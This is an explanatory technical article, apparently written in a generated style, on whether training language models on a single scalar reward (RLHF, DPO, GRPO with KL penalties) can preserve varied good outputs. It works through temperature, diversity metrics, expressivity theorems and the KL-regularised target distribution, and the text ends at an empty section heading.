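# Scalar rewards and output diversity: can one score train a model to give many different good answers?

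## How models are trained on a single score, and how variety is measured

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible text output, and software then draws an output at random according to those probabilities. Developers train the model in two phases. Pretraining fits it to a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training adjusts it so that its outputs are useful to people. Much of post-training consists of raising the scalar reward, a single number that measures how good one output is for one prompt.

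Many prompts, such as requests for a short story or a research idea, have a large number of different good outputs. Can a single score per output represent quality on these prompts? Does training a model to raise that score make it repeat a few good outputs and stop producing others that are just as good?

### Ninety good outputs and one bad one

Even before a model is trained on a reward, the way its outputs are chosen affects how good they are. Suppose that for some prompt a model has ninety good outputs, each with probability 1%, and one bad output with probability 10%. Sampling according to these probabilities gives a good output 90% of the time, but always picking the most likely output gives the bad one.

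Between these two ways of choosing lies a setting called temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, define it as raising every probability to a power and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. With temperature $T$ the power is $1/T$:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a temperature near 0 leaves only the most likely output, and a very high temperature makes all outputs equally likely. At temperature 0.5 the formula squares each probability. The ninety good outputs then have weight 0.0001 each, or 0.009 together, and the bad one has weight 0.01. The bad output's share therefore rises from 10% to 0.01/0.019, or about 53%.

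The same temperature setting helps if the labels are swapped, so that the ninety scattered outputs are wrong and the one with 10% probability is right. A temperature of 0.5 then raises the right answer's probability to 53%. Low temperature favours the individual outputs that are already most likely, whether they are good or bad. An arithmetic problem resembles the swapped case because it has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Experiments are needed to show how often open-ended tasks resemble the original case, in which the bad outputs are much alike.

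The 53% comes from applying the formula to whole outputs, which for a language model would mean summing over every possible text. Models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so software rescales the probabilities of each next token instead, and the results can differ. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, describe a model that answers "close door", "tap cabinet" or "tap door" with probability 30% each and something irrelevant the rest of the time. Lowering the temperature of whole outputs would keep the three answers equally likely. Lowering it token by token favours the two that begin with "tap", because that first word has a combined probability of 60%. In the example above, 53% is exact if all ninety-one outputs begin with different tokens. If the ninety good outputs share a first token and the bad one starts differently, the bad output's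 share at temperature 0.5 falls to about 1%. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which, over part of the range, raising the temperature makes the outputs less varied.

### From imitation to a scalar reward

Given a prompt $x$, a model produces an output $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the output's successive tokens. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions.

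A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) prompts one with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with other politicians, fragments of search-engine text and calendar facts. A post-trained model gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops. Lambert groups the methods that produce this change into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

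Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model by imitation, without a score. Developers collect prompts with example answers and minimise the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples. If the examples for a prompt differ, this loss is lowest when the model reproduces their proportions, so the ideal result of SFT is as varied as its examples.

Preference tuning starts from comparisons, which are often easier to collect than good examples. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one; sometimes another AI model does the marking. The usual way to turn such marks into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each output has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

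$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even split, a lead of 1 means that people choose the higher-scored output 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only differences count: adding the same amount to every output's score for a prompt leaves all the probabilities as they were.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design as a language model with an extra component that outputs one number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the output that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their reward model on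 about 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of outputs that score well. A reward model is reliable only on text like the text in its comparisons, so developers also charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

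$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own outputs. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those same outputs. The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy often produces outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the reward.

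Suppose the reference model gives the ninety-one outputs the probabilities above. A policy that drops the bad output and chooses evenly among the ninety good ones has a divergence of $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.11. A policy that gives the same good output every time has a divergence of $\log 100$, about 4.6. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Kirk and colleagues used, the penalties are roughly 0.005 and 0.23 on the reward scale. Rafailov and colleagues credited the penalty with maintaining diversity and with keeping outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Whether it maintains diversity depends on which policy maximises the whole objective.

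That best policy has an exact formula, and Rafailov and colleagues used it to do without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the comparisons themselves by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of $r$. Each step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly. DPO therefore still trains on a scalar reward, but without a separate reward model.

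### Rewards from an automatic check

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human judgement with a test: does the final number match, does the code run correctly? The resulting verifiable reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm for such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage

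$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If six are right, the advantages are about +0.6 and −1.7. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Two right answers in the same group receive the same advantage whether they use different methods or are word-for-word copies.

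The usual formulation of GRPO includes a KL penalty, but many implementations drop it by setting $\beta$ to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). One example is the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a family of models with public weights and training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes its training as SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then a variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Any of these stages could in principle change how varied the outputs are, but only the last two involve a reward.

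### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

"Variety" here can mean differences among a model's answers to the same prompt, such as sixteen poems about rain, or among its answers to different prompts, such as poems about rain, trains and debt. A model with a different fixed poem for each subject would have plenty of variety across prompts but none within a prompt. A model that drew on the same ten plots for every subject could answer one prompt in different ways, but its answers to a thousand prompts would keep repeating those ten plots.

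Kirk and colleagues measured both. They took 500 prompts and sampled 16 outputs for each. With $D$ as any measure of the diversity of a set, and $O_i$ as the outputs for prompt $i$, their two quantities are

$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{cross-input} = D\big(\{\text{first output of each } O_i\}\big).$$

Per-input diversity is the relevant measure for whether a model has lost good answers to a prompt. Its value also depends on the sampling settings. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6, so the raw figures can be used to compare models within each study but not across the two.

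### The measures

The oldest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, and n-gram diversity is the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number. For example, "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word runs, three of them distinct, which gives 0.75. Long texts score lower simply because they repeat common phrases. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the distinct count by the number expected from equally many random draws, $V\big(1-(\tfrac{V-1}{V})^{m}\big)$, where $m$ is the number of n-grams and $V$ is the vocabulary size. Both versions measure lexical diversity, the variety of wording, so sixteen paraphrases of one story can score high on either.

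Semantic diversity, the variety of meaning, requires some way to compare meanings. Researchers use an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$ is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. Mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of the $K$ outputs:

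$$1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, objected that averages of this sort become insensitive once a sample is fairly varied. They borrowed an alternative from ecology, where the diversity of a forest is the number of equally common species that would give the same entropy. Their Vendi score starts from a table of the similarities between all $n$ outputs, divides it by $n$, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result. These are never negative and sum to one, so they behave like the shares of species:

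$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score estimates how many effectively distinct outputs the sample contains. It ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common.

Two other measures are calculated directly from the output probabilities. Entropy, $H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, is zero when one output is certain and highest when all outputs are equally likely. Collision probability, $C = \sum_y p(y)^2$, is the chance that two independent draws give the same output, and $1/C$ is also an effective number of choices. The table compares the four measures on sixteen outputs split into equal groups, where outputs are identical within a group and completely different between groups. Entropy and collision probability count each group as one outcome.

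| Equal groups among 16 outputs | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score | Entropy (natural log) | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 8 | 2.08 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 2.77 | 0.0625 |

Going from eight kinds of output to sixteen doubles the Vendi score but changes the mean distance by only 0.07. The two measures are still not independent, because both are computed from the same embeddings, as Karouzos and colleagues point out about their own figures. If the embedding network doesn't capture a difference between outputs, neither measure can detect it.

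When outputs are not equally common, entropy and collision probability give different effective numbers of choices, because collision probability gives more weight to the most frequent output. The 91 outputs in the opening example amount to 79 effective choices by entropy and 53 by collision probability. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole outputs reduces these to 17 and 3.6.

None of these measures has a correct value, and random letters would score as highly varied on most of them. One remedy, which Friedman and Dieng recommend, is to measure quality as well. Another is to compare the model with a population it ought to match. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide the model's collision probability by that of the people whose answers it imitates, such as survey respondents. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half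 as many effective choices as the people do, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more varied than they are. They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model, so a model that imitates people closely enough must be about as varied as they are.

Where answers are right or wrong, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ at each attempt, its pass@k on that question is $1-(1-p)^k$. Two models can each be right half the time over a pair of questions and still differ widely in pass@k. If one always solves the first question and never the second, its average pass@16 is 50%. If the other has an even chance on both, its average pass@16 is above 99.99%. *Outcome-based Exploration for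 LLM Reasoning* (2025) therefore treats a fall in pass@k, for $k$ above 1, as a sign of lost diversity. However, pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers. A model that returns the same correct solution sixteen times has the same perfect pass@16 as a model that finds sixteen different ones.

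## Mathematical argument: what a score for single outputs can and cannot express

A scalar reward can represent many different good answers by giving them all the same score. Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs. A, B and C are different but equally good, and D is bad. Giving A, B and C a score of 1 and D a score of 0 fully represents how good each output is. The same scheme works for any number of good outputs.

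A score for single outputs cannot represent a preference for a model that produces A, B and C over a model that produces only A, because reinforcement learning averages the scores.

### Why a varied policy can only tie

For a fixed prompt, the expected reward of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y).$$

Each probability appears once, multiplied by a fixed number, so $J$ is linear in the probabilities. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest score of any output. Since the probabilities sum to one,

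$$r_{\max} - J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r_{\max} - r(y)\big).$$

No term on the right is negative, so the sum is zero only if every output the policy can produce has the top score. If an even mix of A, B and C is optimal, then A has the top score, so a policy that always answers A is also optimal.

A similar result holds for policies that don't maximize expected reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of its outputs' scores, so one or more of those outputs must score at least as high as that average. Whatever the scores are, always giving such an output yields at least as much expected reward as the original policy.

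In the example, always answering A and mixing A, B and C evenly both earn 1.0. Adding the policy's entropy with a weight of 0.1 breaks the tie. The repetitive policy has entropy 0 and the mix has entropy $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, so the totals are 1.0 and about 1.11.

When several outputs earn the same reward, a policy that varies among them has the same expected reward as one that always produces the same one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues that training still tends to concentrate on one output in this case. That claim is about how the policy changes during training.

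The policy with the highest expected reward can mix two answers only if their scores are exactly equal. If A's score is 0.01 higher than B's, that policy always answers A, even though the Bradley–Terry model implies that people choose A over B only 50.25% of the time. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a similar example, with two responses that people like almost equally and a third that they strongly dislike. Better reward models would not remove the problem. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) points out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text really were the best, nobody would want a language model that wrote only that text.

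Korbak also discusses goals about proportions, such as having half of a model's outputs mention a woman. If the best outputs that mention a woman score the same as the best that don't, a 90:10 split is as good as 50:50. If one kind scores higher, the best policy produces only that kind. A developer could reward the rarer kind and stop training once the split is even, but Korbak calls this unprincipled and notes that it doesn't extend easily to several proportions at once.

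The proof covers only the reward term, so it applies in full to training without a KL penalty, as in the reasoning version of Olmo 3. The KL penalty is not linear in the probabilities, so the proof does not extend to it.

### What the theorems on reward cover

The best-known results on what rewards can express come from a different setting, in which an agent moves step by step through a finite set of states. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each definition, they proved that Markov rewards cannot express every task. One task they cannot express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state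 is the agent's position. The acceptable policies are to always move left, right, up or down, and no Markov reward ranks these four above all the others.

Most of this does not apply to one-shot text generation. If a complete text counts as one action, its reward can depend on everything in it, including how the last sentence relates to the first. Abel and colleagues also considered only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. With one prompt, a deterministic policy is just one output. A designer can express any set of acceptable outputs by scoring them 1 and the rest 0, and any ranking by giving better outputs higher scores. The theorem does not cover policies that vary their answers to one prompt, so it leaves open whether a reward can favour such a policy.

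One of their counterexamples does apply to variety across prompts. It has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal too.

For a language model, the states could be a request for a poem about rain and a request for a poem about trains, and the actions could be two plots. The developer wants the poems to have different plots and doesn't mind which poem gets which. Two policies use different plots, and two use the same plot twice. The two different-plot policies have the same combined score as the two same-plot policies, because each total includes all four request-plot scores once. The different-plot policies therefore can't both score higher than both same-plot policies, so the developer has to decide in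 advance which plot each poem gets.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments and checked which sets a reward could express. The share of expressible sets fell as the policies within a set differed more from one another, though the researchers warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

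In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) allow randomised policies. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and the goal is to minimise a convex function of those frequencies. Maximising entropy is one such goal, since negative entropy is convex. They prove that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same optimal policies. Entropy is an example, because every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy and no deterministic policy maximises entropy. With a single prompt, the frequencies are the output probabilities, so the result applies directly to one-shot generation.

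The "enough" in their title refers to a reward that changes during training. After each round, their method sets new rewards based on the policies' outputs so far. If the goal is expected reward plus 0.1 times entropy, one version gives output $y$ the reward $r(y) - 0.1\log d(y)$, up to a constant, where $d(y)$ is its share of all outputs so far. With shares of 49% for A, 25% each for B and C, and 1% for D, the rewards are 1.07, 1.14, 1.14 and 0.46, so the next round favours B and C. The average of all the policies approaches the optimum, but any one of them may repeat a single output. To get the variety, a developer would have to keep every policy and pick one at random for each request.

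### Scoring a set, a seed or a whole policy

Developers can favour variety and still maximise a single score if they score something larger than one output for one prompt. The table applies several such scores to the example with outputs A to D.

| Number to maximise | What it belongs to | Always A | A, B and C equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | One output | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best score in two draws | A pair of outputs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
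| Share of the three good outputs found in two draws | A pair of outputs | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Score for the output that a random seed calls for | A seed and an output | 0.33 | 1.00 if the output always matches the seed |
| Average score plus 0.1 × entropy | The whole policy | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Scoring a set of outputs does not automatically favour variety. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, note that averaging the rewards in a set reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. They reserve the term "set reinforcement learning" for set scores whose expected value no fixed score for single outputs can reproduce. Using the best score in the set, as pass@k does, does not ensure variety either. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such objectives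 always have a deterministic optimum.

To favour variety, the set score has to give less credit for duplicates. GX-Chen and colleagues replace the single reward with several reward functions. In the example there would be three: one that pays 1 for A and nothing else, one for B and one for C. They take the best reward in the set under each function and average the results. With $n$ draws and probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, the expected score is

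$$\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i \in \{A,B,C\}} \big(1 - (1-p_i)^n\big).$$

For a set of two draws, this is 1/3 if the policy always answers A and 5/9 if it mixes the three evenly. The paper proves that the even mix is the only optimum for any set of two or more. If the three functions have unequal weights, the best mix also depends on the size of the set. By the paper's formula, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give output probabilities of about 61%, 35% and 3% for sets of two, but 35%, 33% and 31% for sets of sixteen.

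*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) explains that a set score can always be converted back into a score for one output. An output's score is then the average score of the sets it would form with other outputs from the current policy. In the example, if the policy always answers A, another A gives a pair worth 1/3 and a B gives a pair worth 2/3. If the policy always answers B, an A gives a pair worth 2/3 and another B gives a pair worth 1/3. The linearity proof does not apply to this score because it depends on the policy.

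Some set scores favour variety too strongly. One approach multiplies each output's reward by the share of the other outputs that differ from it. Always giving the correct answer A then earns 0, because no output differs from another, while giving A half the time and the wrong answer D half the time earns 0.25. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this ranks a policy that is wrong half the time above one that is always right. Their own objective gives the always-right policy 0.33 and the other 0.25. Both methods require information about which outputs count as different, which the scores of 1 and 0 do not contain.

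A model can also write a list of several answers as one output, as in *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), where one reward applies to the entire list. This gives variety within the list. However, the list is now the single output, so the linearity proof applies to lists, and a policy that returns the same list A, B, C to every user can be optimal.

The variety can instead come from the input. Suppose software adds a random seed of 1, 2 or 3 to the prompt, and the score is 1 only for A with seed 1, B with seed 2 and C with seed 3. The best policy always gives the same output for a given seed, but produces all three outputs equally often across many requests. Each score still applies to a single output, but the prompt now includes the seed. If the score ignores the seed, always answering A is optimal again. The seed therefore helps only if the developer has assigned different outputs to different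 seeds, which requires knowing the kinds of good output in advance. More specific prompts work the same way. Asking for a sad story and then a funny one produces two different stories, but it doesn't add variety for a user who asks only for a story.

An algorithm can also learn the assignment. Zahavy and colleagues analyse DIAYN, a method for training an agent in diverse skills, in which a classifier is trained to infer the seed $z$ from the states the agent visits. With outputs in place of states, the reward would be $\log p(z \mid y) - \log p(z)$. If three equally likely seeds lead to three different outputs, the reward is $\log 3$, about 1.10. If all three lead to A, the classifier can do no better than chance and the reward is 0. This method needs no list of kinds, but its reward again depends on the policy. The reward for three different outputs is also just as high if one of them is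 D, so a separate score for quality is still necessary.

Adding entropy, or any other strictly concave function of the probabilities, to the expected reward makes the score a property of the whole policy instead of single outputs. Strictly concave means that a mixture of two different policies always scores higher than the corresponding average of their scores. The optimum is therefore unique, because if two different policies tied for best, a mixture of them would score higher than either. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives by which rankings of randomised policies each can produce. It proves that regularised reinforcement learning, which includes entropy terms, can express tasks that several of the others cannot, and vice versa.

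The entropy objective is also an average over single outputs, with $r(y) - 0.1\log\pi(y)$ in place of $r(y)$. Korbak makes the same point about the KL penalty and calls the result a parametric reward, because it changes with the policy's parameters. At the optimum, $r(y) - 0.1\log\pi(y)$ is the same for every output, since otherwise moving some probability to an output with a higher value would raise the objective. So $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)/0.1}$. A, B and C each get almost exactly a third, and D gets about 0.0015%.

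With an entropy term, D's share is never zero, which GX-Chen and colleagues consider a defect. They also object that a policy with a lower average reward can rank above one with a higher reward. For example, a policy that answers D 3% of the time and otherwise mixes A, B and C evenly has a total of 1.09, compared with 1.0 for always answering A. Someone who wants variety might accept the lower average reward.

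The bigger difficulty for text is the number of bad outputs. If there were a million outputs like D instead of one, the same formula would give them 94% of the probability in total. Entropy doesn't distinguish between a new story, a paraphrase and gibberish, as long as each is a different text. Language-model training therefore usually penalises distance from a reference model instead of rewarding entropy, because the reference model already gives most gibberish a very low probability.

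## Mathematical argument: what training with a KL penalty aims at

The linearity proof shows that training on expected reward alone does not reward a policy for varying its answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) called the outcome "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Better exploration would not prevent it, since even a perfect search ends with a policy that writes only the highest-scoring texts. The paper cited earlier work on translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue in which models trained this way became less fluent and less varied.

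Korbak and colleagues argued that the KL penalty, which developers were already using, changes the nature of the problem, because training with it aims to match a particular probability distribution. They read the reference model as a prior belief about what text should look like, the reward as evidence, and the target distribution as the updated belief. They argued that this explains why penalised training can keep the fluency and diversity of the original model. Whether it does depends on how varied the target distribution is and how close the trained model can get to it.

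### The target distribution

For one prompt, the penalised objective is an average over the policy's outputs:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

As with the entropy term, the quantity in brackets is the same for every output at the optimum. Setting the bracket equal to a constant and solving for $\pi$ gives the target distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

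DPO is based on this exact formula. The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as preserving the base policy while tilting it. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Kappen and Todorov derived the formula in control theory in the 2000s, Ziebart derived the version with an entropy bonus in 2010, and researchers working on language models later largely rediscovered it.

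Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, also from 2022, rewrote the whole objective around the target. By the formula above, $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

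Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the left side means reducing the policy's divergence from the target to zero. We choose this target only indirectly, through the reward, the reference model and $\beta$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, of which A and B are good and C is bad, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.1$, the target gives A 66.7%, B 33.3% and C about 0.0005%. A policy that matches the target has an objective value of 0.989. A policy that always answers A gets the full reward of 1, but its penalty of $0.1 \times \log(1/0.6)$, about 0.051, lowers its objective value to 0.949. The penalty accounts for this difference, since without it a policy that mixes A and B would tie with one that always answers A.

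However, the target scores only 0.041 higher than the repetitive policy, and the margin shrinks as $\beta$ decreases. At $\beta = 0.01$, the target still splits A and B two to one, but the margin is only 0.004.

### Equal and nearly equal scores

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two outputs by dividing their target probabilities, so that $Z$ cancels:

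$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the outputs keep the ratio they had in the reference model, so A stays twice as likely as B at every value of $\beta$. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that when there are many levels of reward, the optimum still preserves the reference proportions within each level.

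Small errors in the scores quickly change this result. For example, a reward model might give A a score of 1.1 even though A is no better than B.

| $\beta$ | Target for A, B and C, equal scores for A and B | Target for A, B and C, A scored 0.1 too high | A-to-B ratio with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0%, 32.0%, 3.9% | 66.3%, 30.0%, 3.7% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 65.7%, 32.8%, 1.5% | 70.0%, 28.7%, 1.3% | 2.4 |
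| 0.1 | 66.7%, 33.3%, almost 0 | 84.5%, 15.5%, almost 0 | 5.4 |
| 0.05 | 66.7%, 33.3%, almost 0 | 93.7%, 6.3%, almost 0 | 14.8 |
| 0.01 | 66.7%, 33.3%, almost 0 | 99.998%, 0.002%, almost 0 | about 44,000 |

An error of 0.1 is small on the scale of the Bradley–Terry model, where it corresponds to people choosing A over B 52.5% of the time, or odds of about 1.105 to 1. The target multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which is 1.105 raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the factor equals the odds with which people prefer A. At 0.05, the value that Kirk and colleagues used, it is 7.4. At 0.01 it is about 22,000, which turns a barely noticeable preference among people into a near-certain choice by the model.

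GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$. At that value, the factor for a reward lead of 0.1 is about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. If a single output has the highest reward, the target concentrates on that output as $\beta$ approaches zero. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) derives this limit for image generators.

Unequal rewards can also offset an imbalance in the reference model. If B had the extra 0.1 instead of A, the two would be equally likely at $\beta = 0.1/\log 2$, about 0.144, and B would be more likely below that. GX-Chen and colleagues checked such a prediction in a small simulation with two groups of good outputs, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and one with a reward of 1.0 that was rarer under the reference model. By the formula, the optimum should switch from the common group to the better one at a $\beta$ of about 0.132, and in the simulation the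 switch came between 0.15 and 0.10. Their method, MARA, evens out the probabilities of good outputs by adding reward to the rarer ones.

### Is the collapse built in?

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that under common settings the objective is "by construction, non-diverse". The two settings they name are a weak KL penalty with varied rewards, and equal rewards for correct answers that have very different probabilities under the reference model.

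The table supports them for varied rewards. At a small $\beta$, perfect training would almost eliminate B because of a scoring error few people would notice. A learned reward model gives each text its own real number, so exact ties between different good answers should be rare.

The phrase is too strong when rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if it gives every high-reward output a high probability. If the reference model gave A a probability of 0.899 and B 0.001, the target would favour A by 899 to 1 and fail this test, but the reference model would fail it by the same ratio. Training that reached the target would remove C and leave the balance between A and B unchanged. Diversity over all outputs can fall as the bad ones disappear, but diversity among correct answers would not. If a model trained on equal rewards does narrow its range of correct answers,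 the cause must be how training moves the policy or what the model can represent, not the target. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, attributes the narrowing to an objective that does not distinguish between correct answers, combined with the dynamics of training, which the next section covers.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) claims the opposite. The paper trains one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them, and an appendix offers a proof that its KL penalty and entropy bonus prevent mode collapse. The proof uses the target formula. If the reference model gives every output a positive probability, so does the target, because an exponential is never zero. The paper concludes from this that the policy cannot collapse to a deterministic one.

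The mathematics is right, but it rules out only a probability of exactly zero. In the last row of the table, B has a positive probability, but a user would have to sample about 44,000 answers to expect to see it once. A language model that computes its token probabilities in the standard way never gives any text a probability of exactly zero, with or without a penalty, so the guarantee doesn't distinguish varied models from repetitive ones. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-valued outputs as the weight of the penalty approaches zero.

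They trained with weights of 0.01 on both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. A formula in the appendix of GX-Chen and colleagues covers this combination:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\, e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)},$$

where $\eta$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. With both at 0.01, the bonus replaces the reference model's ratio of 2 by its square root and halves the exponent. If A is scored 0.1 too high, the target then favours it by about 210 to 1. That is far milder than 44,000 to 1, but B still appears in fewer than one answer in 200.

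### Reversing the KL divergence

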